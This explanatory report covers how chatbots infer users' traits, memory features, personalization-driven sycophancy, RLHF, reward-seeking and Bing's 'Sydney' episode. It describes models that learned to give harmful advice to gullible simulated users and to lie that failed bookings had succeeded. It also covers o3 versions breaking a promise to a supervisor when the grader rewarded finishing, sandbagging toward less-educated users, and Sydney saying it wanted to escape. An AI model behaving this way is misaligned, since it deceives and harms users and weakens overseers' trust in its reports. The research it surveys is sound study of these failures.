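Researchers asked 30 questions for each trait and generated two responses to each question, one for each of two contrasting users. GPT-4 then matched the responses to the correct users for 93% to 100% of the questions.

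Some of the changes were harmful. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot initially suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it responded that there were no direct flights. Choi and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that personalization is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. A traveller on a tight budget might well want to hear about the cheaper flights first, but would be unlikely to endorse being falsely told that there were no direct ones.

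Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that displayed the four guesses beside the conversation and let users correct them. The 19 people who tried it, mostly from science or technology backgrounds, generally appreciated seeing the guesses, and the dashboard helped them notice biased responses.

### How good the guesses are

The accuracy of 94% to 98% comes from conversations that a model had written to display a trait. Real people usually reveal less. Choi and colleagues trained a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, and tested it on real conversations with Llama-3.1-8B. The decoder identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama to guess. It predicted which gender Llama would assume when writing an imaginary biography or obituary of the user 73% of the time, so Llama's assumptions were probably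 often wrong.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, compared artificial and natural clues directly in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Probes that they trained on explicit statements about the user scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar statements, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. (A correct answer here is one that matches the model's own guess about the user, whether or not that guess is true.)

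To change a model's guesses about its user, Holmov and colleagues compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and inserted them into a copy of the model that had not read the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the copy answered questions about the user as the original did. Editing the 128 numbers then changed Llama-3.1-8B's answers about a chosen trait 78% of the time, compared with 21% for an older method. In one example, lowering the user's inferred income led the model to recommend cheaper travel. Changing the user's inferred intentions also affected how often the model refused requests.

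However, editing one trait also changed the answers about other traits 37% of the time on average. If a dashboard has a separate control for each trait, adjusting one may therefore affect others.

When a conversation gives few clues about the user, a model assumes a default one. In the three models Holmov and colleagues studied, this user was male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though the models had low confidence in most of these traits. But when Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. The gender Llama-3.1 assumes seems to depend on the method used to detect it.

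Chatbots can also infer a user's political views. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students ask a chatbot whatever they normally would for two weeks, then asked two models to guess each student's politics from the conversations. Most of the conversations were about things like coursework, writing and everyday advice, but the students rated the guess as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.

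### Unequal responses

A wrong or irrelevant guess about the user matters most when it makes the response worse. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research on "sandbagging", in which a model may give worse answers to people who appear less educated. These users may also be less able to spot the errors.

A model can also react to a user's apparent native language. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They used one model to turn Claude's activations into a written description and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly referred to a user whose first language was really Russian, well before the response began.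 The Anthropic researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The training examples are the stronger evidence, because the written descriptions often contain false details.

More recent models also respond differently to particular people. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which puts the user's account email address in the model's context. They kept the tasks the same but varied the user's identity, using 280 identities that included well-known AI researchers, celebrities and ordinary Americans.

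Average differences were small. Claude Sonnet 5 was 1.4 percentage points less confident in predictions of its own behaviour when the user was a famous AI researcher. But some individuals got quite different treatment when they made borderline requests, such as asking how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes. Compared with the average member of the public, Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, got substantive help 8.1 percentage points more often, while the linguist Emily Bender got it 13 points less often.

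Few users are famous enough for this to affect them. But invented people with the same employers as the famous researchers also got somewhat different responses, so an ordinary work email address may change the responses a user gets. Users would struggle to notice, since the model's written reasoning mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of trials.

### How a memory feature works

Suppose a user tells a chatbot in March that she is allergic to nuts, then asks it for a birthday cake recipe in June. A memory feature can connect the two conversations in four steps.

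1. *Extraction.* A language model reads the March conversation and writes a short note about the allergy.
2. *Storage.* The software saves the note with others about the same user.
3. *Retrieval.* When the June message arrives, the software looks for relevant notes. It often does this by converting the message and the notes into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picking the notes whose lists are closest to the message's. It can also skip this step and use a short profile in full.
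4. *Insertion.* The software adds the notes to the context, sometimes with an instruction to personalize the response.

Mistakes can happen at any step. The model that extracts information about the user might record a passing mood as a lasting trait, or the software might retrieve a note about the user's peanut allergy when they ask about the history of peanut farming.

Users can usually read and delete saved notes or turn the feature off. In Claude Code, the notes are text files that the user can open and edit. Deleting them doesn't remove everything the model receives about the user. In the version that Zhong and colleagues tested, the model received the account's email address separately. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can use a person's search history and that Meta's AI app draws on activity from Facebook and Instagram. They also found little public information about how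 companies extract notes and present them to the model, so users can't tell from a list of saved notes which ones affected a particular response.

### Do personal details make a model more agreeable?

Jain and colleagues used their students' conversations to test this. They took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only stories in which the forum had decided that the poster did. They rewrote the stories so that any student might plausibly have told them, and asked five models whether the user was in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the responses, and its classifications matched the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

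Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a sycophantic response 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile was associated with an increase of 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

The complete conversations had much less effect on the first three models, with increases of 12, 2 and 4 points, even though the profiles were only summaries of those conversations. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because they inserted each profile with a prompt telling the model to personalize its response, but gave no such instruction with the conversations. Llama 4 Scout showed the reverse pattern, a 25-point increase with the conversations and no significant change with the profiles.

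Even unrelated text sometimes had an effect. When Jain and colleagues filled the context with artificial conversations about facts and writing tasks, sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Llama figure should be treated with caution because the model produced gibberish with many of the long contexts, and the researchers had to exclude 55% of the artificial contexts. A model that breaks down so often may not be behaving normally in the remaining cases either.

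Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a larger and more tightly controlled experiment, in a paper that also examines how training can reward agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing when it shouldn't. They then tested 14 models with different material in front of the message:

- A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average.
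- A profile of a different user made little difference.
- A long series of unrelated questions and answers about maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points.
- When the same long series came between the correct profile and the message, the increase was only 2.42 points.

The correct profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. The wrong profile had a weak effect, which suggests that a match between the profile and the message matters more than the mere presence of personal details. But personal conversations raised agreement slightly even when they came from another user.

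| | Jain and colleagues | Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details | Two weeks of real use by 38 students | Invented users |
| Test material | 10 stories in which the user was at fault | 3,298 messages inviting unwarranted agreement |
| What counts as failure | No suggestion that the user did wrong | No challenge to a claim that needs one |
| Models | 5 | 14 |
| Effect of a profile | No significant change to +45 points | +0.3 to +21.4 points |
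| Effect of unrelated text | Up to +15 points | −1.45 points on average |

Both experiments included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its 45-point increase in the first is more than twice the largest increase for any model in the second, so the designs must account for much of the difference. One likely reason is the instruction to personalize. Another is that the ten stories required a moral judgement of the user, which leaves more room for leniency than a factual error does. The unrelated text also differed, and ordinary chatbot conversations may encourage an accommodating tone more than technical questions do.

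The first experiment used more realistic personal details but only ten stories. The second used far more test messages and had better controls, but it is presented as a stress test, not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in use. Neither tested a commercial memory feature. It seems safe to conclude that a profile can increase sycophancy in many models, but the size of the increase in any particular product is unknown.

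A third experiment gives some support to the suspicion about instructions. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) used 250 cases from the same Reddit forum and gave nine models a randomly chosen user profile without instructions for using it. The models' replies became more sympathetic in tone, but didn't systematically place more or less blame on the user. Because the models and profiles also differed from those of Jain and colleagues, confirming that the instructions made the difference would require a test that varied only the instructions.

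Personal details can also affect how a model presents public issues. Jain and colleagues asked their students to rate how closely a model's explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Giving the model access to a student's conversations made no significant difference on average. But the better a model had guessed the student's politics, the closer its explanations came to the student's views, by up to half a point on a four-point scale.

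### Notes that do not belong in the response

A memory feature can also make a response worse without making it more agreeable. Someone who often discusses cooking might ask for the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two ways of sending web pages, and get an explanation full of kitchen comparisons. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) call this over-personalization in *OP-Bench*, which uses 1,700 test items to measure three forms of it: irrelevant personal references, repetitive responses and sycophancy.

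In tests of six models with several memory systems, adding memory lowered scores by between 26.2% and 61.1% compared with the same model without memory. Part of that drop was inevitable, because a model without memory has no stored notes to use irrelevantly. GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 out of 100 for avoiding irrelevant references when it had no memory, and 38 with one of the more elaborate systems.

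The sycophancy results are more informative because a model can agree with a false statement with or without notes. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting users' factual errors fell from 81 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it, depending on the system. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 89 to between 56 and 62.

Hu and colleagues traced the problem partly to retrieval. The memory systems returned notes even when none were relevant, probably because their designers wanted to avoid missing anything useful. The models' attention heads gave the notes more than twice as much weight as the user's question, after adjusting for length, though attention weight is only a rough guide to what determines a response. Better matching wouldn't fully solve the problem, because some of the misleading notes closely resembled the question.

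### What personalization improves

OP-Bench measures only the harm that notes do, not benefits such as leaving the nuts out of a cake. Hu and colleagues therefore also used LoCoMo, which tests how well a system recalls and uses facts from long conversation histories. With GPT-4o-mini, a memory system called MEMOS scored 78 out of 100 on LoCoMo, compared with 49 for simple retrieval of past text. But it also over-personalized more, so it scored lower on OP-Bench, with 42 against 56 for simple retrieval. A user who wants a chatbot to remember a complicated medical history might reasonably accept more over-personalization in exchange for better recall, while someone who mostly asks unrelated factual questions would gain little.

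Personal details can also make advice more critical. Kelley and Riedl gave models 250 personal questions with and without a user profile, and had another model compare each pair of responses. The personalized response was more emotionally supportive in 66% of pairs, but more accepting of the user's framing in only 27%. If someone asks how to make an oversensitive flatmate toughen up, for example, a response accepts the framing by offering techniques and challenges it by suggesting that the flatmate may have a point.

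Kelley and Riedl measured this gain in independence, but not whether anyone made better decisions as a result. They had also removed most of the background from the questions, so the profile gave the model something to base a challenge on. Real users often supply that background themselves, which could make the gain smaller.

In debates, personalization had the opposite effect. After a model had defended a position and the user had strongly disagreed, the personalized response was the more open to the user's view in 73% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl argue that personal details strengthen whatever role the model is playing, making an adviser more willing to question the user and a debating partner more willing to give way.

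The debate result may partly reflect politeness. In a longer test, the researchers counted how often one model, Qwen3 235B, abandoned its position over ten rounds of argument. A profile of the opponent alone didn't significantly increase the rate, but the rate rose when the opponent argued from personal experience. The model may have given way more to the personal arguments than to what it knew about the opponent.

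A model can have a user's details without becoming much more sycophantic. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in Jain and colleagues' experiment, and Claude Opus 4.6 changed by only 0.3 points in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment. Some Claude models had sycophancy rates close to zero without a user profile, so their developer had probably already dealt with much of the problem.

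## Why does training on human approval produce agreement?

Post-training can make a model more likely to agree with its users or more likely to object, depending on which responses earn high scores. People have traditionally supplied many of those scores, and they sometimes rate a response higher because it agrees with them. This is the usual explanation for sycophancy, and it is partly right. But recent experiments suggest that much of the agreement arises earlier in training, and that scoring software can reward it too.

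### From comparisons to scores

The best-known way to train a model on approval is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which usually has three steps:

1. *Comparison.* The model writes two responses to the same message, and a person chooses the better one.
2. *Scoring.* The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which can give any response a score.
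3. *Update.* The original model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the original model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward model's scores should predict people's choices. The usual formula is

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the function that Chen and colleagues' probe used to turn a total into a probability. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 73%. The comparisons record which response won, but not why. A person may have chosen A because it was accurate, well organised or flattering, and all these reasons end up in a single number.

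Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe what the update would achieve if it worked perfectly:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the old model gives response $y$ to message $x$, and $\beta$ is how strongly training favours high-scoring responses. Developers limit $\beta$ because a model that moves too far from the old one may produce strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

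Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, shows how to rewrite the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, which makes this possible. The choices between pairs of responses still determine what the model learns.

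### When approval outweighs accuracy

Companies usually combine several reward signals. In an invented example with only two, the reward is

$$\text{reward} = w \times \text{accuracy} + (1-w) \times \text{approval}$$

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the café she wants to open will be profitable within three months. A response that points out she has forgotten the rent scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval. Another response, which agrees with her and adds sound advice about suppliers, scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.95 for approval.

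| Weight on approval | Reward for correcting | Reward for agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.800 | 0.590 |
| 40% | 0.700 | 0.680 |
| 45% | 0.675 | 0.703 |
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.770 |

The correcting response scores 0.4 higher than the agreeing one on accuracy and 0.55 lower on approval. If $w$ is the weight on accuracy, the two rewards are equal when $0.4w = 0.55(1-w)$, which makes the weight on approval $0.4/0.95$, or about 42%. Above that, the agreeing response gets the higher reward, even if accuracy still has more than half the weight.

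Near that point, a small change in the weight can have a large effect, even if nobody decided to reward flattery. Suppose the old model gives the two responses equally often and $\beta$ is 50. Shapira and colleagues' formula then predicts that the new model agrees with the user 27% of the time if approval carries 40% of the weight, and 80% of the time if it carries 45%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

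They also generated several ordinary responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. With more candidates, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. Training on approval can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. The reward models for commercial chatbots are private and may reward agreement more or less often than the public ones.

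### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, so user approval had more influence on training.

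OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly gave good results. The model did well in offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared sets of prompts. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style than flattery. None of the tests OpenAI required for a launch specifically measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between the good results and the testers' impressions, and it launched the model.

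The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. The A/B tests were a particularly poor safeguard because they relied on thumbs ratings, choices between two responses and usage patterns. They therefore measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups should do well on them.

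This case is the most direct evidence that a change in training can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic, but weaker evidence about which change was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't include an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs ratings may have caused most of the problem or only a little of it. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

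### Do people simply prefer flattery?

If users' ratings favour agreement, it may simply be because people like flattery. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful response in each pair. They used GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, then worked out how well each feature predicted the workers' choices when the others stayed the same.

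Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response the workers chose. But no single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the workers also favoured truthful responses.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot. The reward model scored a response that supported the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. The lack of explanation in the bare corrections probably accounts for much of the 95% figure. The sycophantic responses also had an advantage because each was the highest-scoring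 of 4,096 attempts. People comparing the same kinds of response usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was hard to spot. They had no internet access, so some may have chosen the false response because it convinced them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who ran the experiment on user profiles described above, checked whether people prefer agreement even when it is unwarranted. They analyzed preference data from HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Chatbot Arena contains the public's votes between responses from different models, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. A language model rated how agreeable each response was on a seven-point scale.

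| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, but ties were the most common result in all three datasets. The preference was often strongest where agreement was warranted. When users made valid factual claims, for example, the difference was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

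The datasets differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the kind of question that Tom and Daniel asked. People favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment they slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and setting affect people's choices. Someone voting on Chatbot Arena may pick the response they personally like, whereas a Community Alignment participant may think more about values.

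Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement most when the person rating the responses also wrote the message, because that person is likely to share any mistake in it. This could explain part of the contrast, since thumbs ratings in ChatGPT come from the people who wrote the messages. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't properly test the conjecture.

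Sharma and colleagues found a modest preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, allowing for truthfulness as a separate feature. The newer results are mostly consistent with theirs and also show a modest preference. But this preference varies with the kind of claim and the people who judge it, so "people prefer flattery" is too broad an explanation.

Even if most users in a dataset are right, a model trained on it may learn that agreeing earns a high score, and then agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the datasets to test it.

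### Agreement before preference training

If training on human approval were the main cause of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic before that training. It usually follows *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three small open models after each stage, giving nine comparisons.

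After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Supervised fine-tuning often had a much larger effect. In a test of whether models flatter users when giving personal advice, it raised scores from between 41% and 53% to between 74% and 84%.

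Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than human preferences. Approval could still indirectly influence the early stage of training. OpenAI says its example responses come from people or existing models. If an existing model has learned to agree with users, a model trained on its examples may learn to do the same.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why researchers have disagreed about where sycophancy begins. A model that changes its answer may have given a lot of weight to the user's suggestion, or it may have been unsure to begin with. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%, which is odds of 8 to 1. A user's suggestion must shift those odds more than eightfold to make the wrong answer the more likely one. If post-training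 makes a model more confident, the model may change its answer less often while giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

Yao and colleagues measured both things in 13 versions of models from five families, using multiple-choice questions. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins:

- *Deferring to a claim in the question.* If the question came with a remark such as "I think the answer is B", even models without any post-training moved towards B. A professor's opinion moved them more than that of someone who was usually wrong.
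- *Giving way to an objection.* If the user objected after the model had answered, models without post-training mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version gave way more often.

When the objection named a different answer, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers almost as often as loosely held ones. A model that treated the objection as evidence should have kept more of its firmly held answers, so this looks more like a habit of complying with objections.

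Preference training can also add sycophancy when nothing in the comparisons seems to reward it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, became sycophantic during preference training. Training it only to imitate the preferred responses, without the rejected ones, increased sycophancy by less than half as much. The contrast between preferred and rejected responses therefore seems to matter, even when the subject is neutral.

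Yang and colleagues tested the same model and found that preference training raised its score on all three tests, but only by 2 to 4 points. Both papers report an increase, but they differ on how sycophantic the model was beforehand. All these models have 8 billion weights or fewer, and companies that run larger chatbots rarely release the intermediate versions needed for this comparison. People outside those companies therefore don't know how much each training stage contributes to sycophancy in ChatGPT or Claude.

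### Kindness as a training goal

Many developers now replace some human raters with language models. They give each model a *rubric*, a written list of what to reward. Fatigue and flattery don't change a rubric, but the model can still reward agreement if the developer words the rubric badly.

To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 desirable values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to lead a judge to favour sycophantic responses. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value from a request that didn't mention sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

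The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. For each value, they trained one copy with a rubric that emphasised it and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the copies trained on the opposites. The gap had grown from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 2.95. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points.

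The average overstates how much a well-meant rubric would add, because it compares that rubric with one that discouraged the same value. A neutral rubric produced a rate of 37.89%, about 2 points below the first group. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also picked values likely to cause sycophancy. Some of the 20 other values they chose at random reduced it. The experiment shows that a kind-sounding rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but it does not estimate how often this happens in commercial training.

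Training a model to sound kind can have a larger effect, even without scores from people or software. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a language model rewrite chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content the same. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer versions.

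The warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than that of the original models across questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. In a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmer chatbots were "up to 30% less accurate", but this figure describes the worst results rather than the average.

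The training process itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved when three of the models were trained on a cold, direct style instead. All but one small warm model did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily have missed the problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and accommodation go together in the human writing that models learn from. People often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so a model that learns to sound warm may also learn to avoid contradicting people. Telling models to be warm in the system prompt had a similar effect, but a weaker and less consistent one than training did.

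Many companies want their chatbots to sound friendly, so the result is relevant to real products. But the researchers trained the models only for style, whereas a company can also reward accuracy, so a friendly commercial chatbot may be more accurate than these models.

### When only a few users reward bad advice

A model that can tell users apart may learn to treat them differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. Some users were easily influenced and gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them, while the others rewarded sound advice.

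Even when only 2% of users were described as gullible, the model learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earned the highest reward, because giving everyone the same advice would have lost approval from one group or the other. The model could tell the groups apart because each conversation included a description of the user's character. In a separate check, the effect persisted when the descriptions no longer called these users gullible.

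Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the change. After training with users of whom 2% were susceptible, the model scored about the same on them as the original. Those tests contain few of the cues that triggered the harmful advice.

Attempts to prevent the problem also had mixed results. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book travel, but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. After the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but began to discourage people from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy setting, adding general safety examples didn't reduce the harmful advice much, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

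Williams, Carroll and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward harmful behaviour. Their experiment can't show how many real people would reward it, or whether any company's chatbot has learned to target those people. It does show that a company can't rule out such targeting just by checking that most users get good advice. The company would also have to examine conversations with the people most likely to reward bad advice.

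### Following the grader

In all these experiments, agreement was a way to earn a high score. A model could also learn, more generally, to do whatever it predicts will score well. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the score matches the developer's intentions, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a model that follows those intentions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a training run. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

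The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the *grader*, the software that scores responses in training, preferred one style of code, and users preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. If the two copies then wrote code in different styles, the difference would show whose preference the model followed. They repeated the test with OpenAI's leadership in place of users.

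Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more strongly than earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between the preferences of users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed much less during training. So the later versions had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to any stated preference.

Another task tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but breaking the promise would help it finish the work. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

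| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it had learned the opposite. If the same tendency carried over to ordinary conversation, a chatbot might flatter users when it expected to be rewarded for approval and correct them when it expected to be rewarded for accuracy. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this, since they studied mostly short programming tasks.

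The researchers' evidence comes from a real company's training run, so it is more relevant to commercial models than an experiment on a small model built for the purpose. But it covers only one run, OpenAI never released these versions, and the extra training on invented documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. ChatGPT users therefore can't infer from the results how often the model they use puts a high score ahead of their interests, but OpenAI and other developers have a reason to check for reward-seeking throughout training.

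## Why does a chatbot's behaviour change over a long conversation?

In February 2023, Microsoft released a preview of a new Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the New York Times, tested it in a two-hour conversation. According to Fortune (2023), it told him that its name was actually Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. NDTV quotes one of its messages: "You're married, but you don't love your spouse."

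Roose had partly led the chatbot there by asking about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality (*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, 2023). In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) compared the transcript to improvised theatre, with the chatbot following Roose's lead. But when Roose changed the subject by asking for help buying a garden rake, it gave him sensible advice and then went back to talking about love.

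Bing's chatbot gave hostile replies to other users too. The Verge reported that when someone asked for showings of the new Avatar film, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" for disagreeing.

GeekWire reported that Microsoft published an explanation the night before Roose's column appeared. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke responses outside its "designed tone". The company explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft thought most people wouldn't run into the tone problem, because it took a lot of prompting.

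Within days, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It also had users clear the context after each session. In a later update, it raised the session limit to six turns and let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" tones.

The limit was a sensible emergency measure, but it couldn't be used to find out what had gone wrong, because clearing the context removes the user's provocations, the chatbot's declarations of love and everything else at once.

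### Three possible causes

Since the weights stay fixed, a change during a long chat has to come from the growing context or from chance. The context could have this effect in at least three ways:

- *Fading instructions.* Attention heads divide a fixed total of weight among the tokens they read, so new text competes with the system prompt. A system prompt of 500 tokens makes up half the context when the conversation is also 500 tokens long, but only about 2% when the conversation reaches 20,000 tokens. If instructions lose influence, the model should go back to whatever it does without them.
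- *Self-continuation.* The model may take its cue from its own earlier responses. If this is the main cause, a new tone should persist after the user stops encouraging it.
- *The pull of the latest message.* The model may match its persona to whatever the user has just typed. In that case, the persona should change as soon as the messages do, and change back just as easily.

Microsoft's point about tone resembles the explanation that the latest message influences the chatbot's reply. The rake episode fits self-continuation better, because the chatbot returned to talking about love after Roose had dropped the subject. One transcript can't show which explanation is right, though, and nobody outside the companies could examine that model's internal workings.

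### Measuring distance from the default persona

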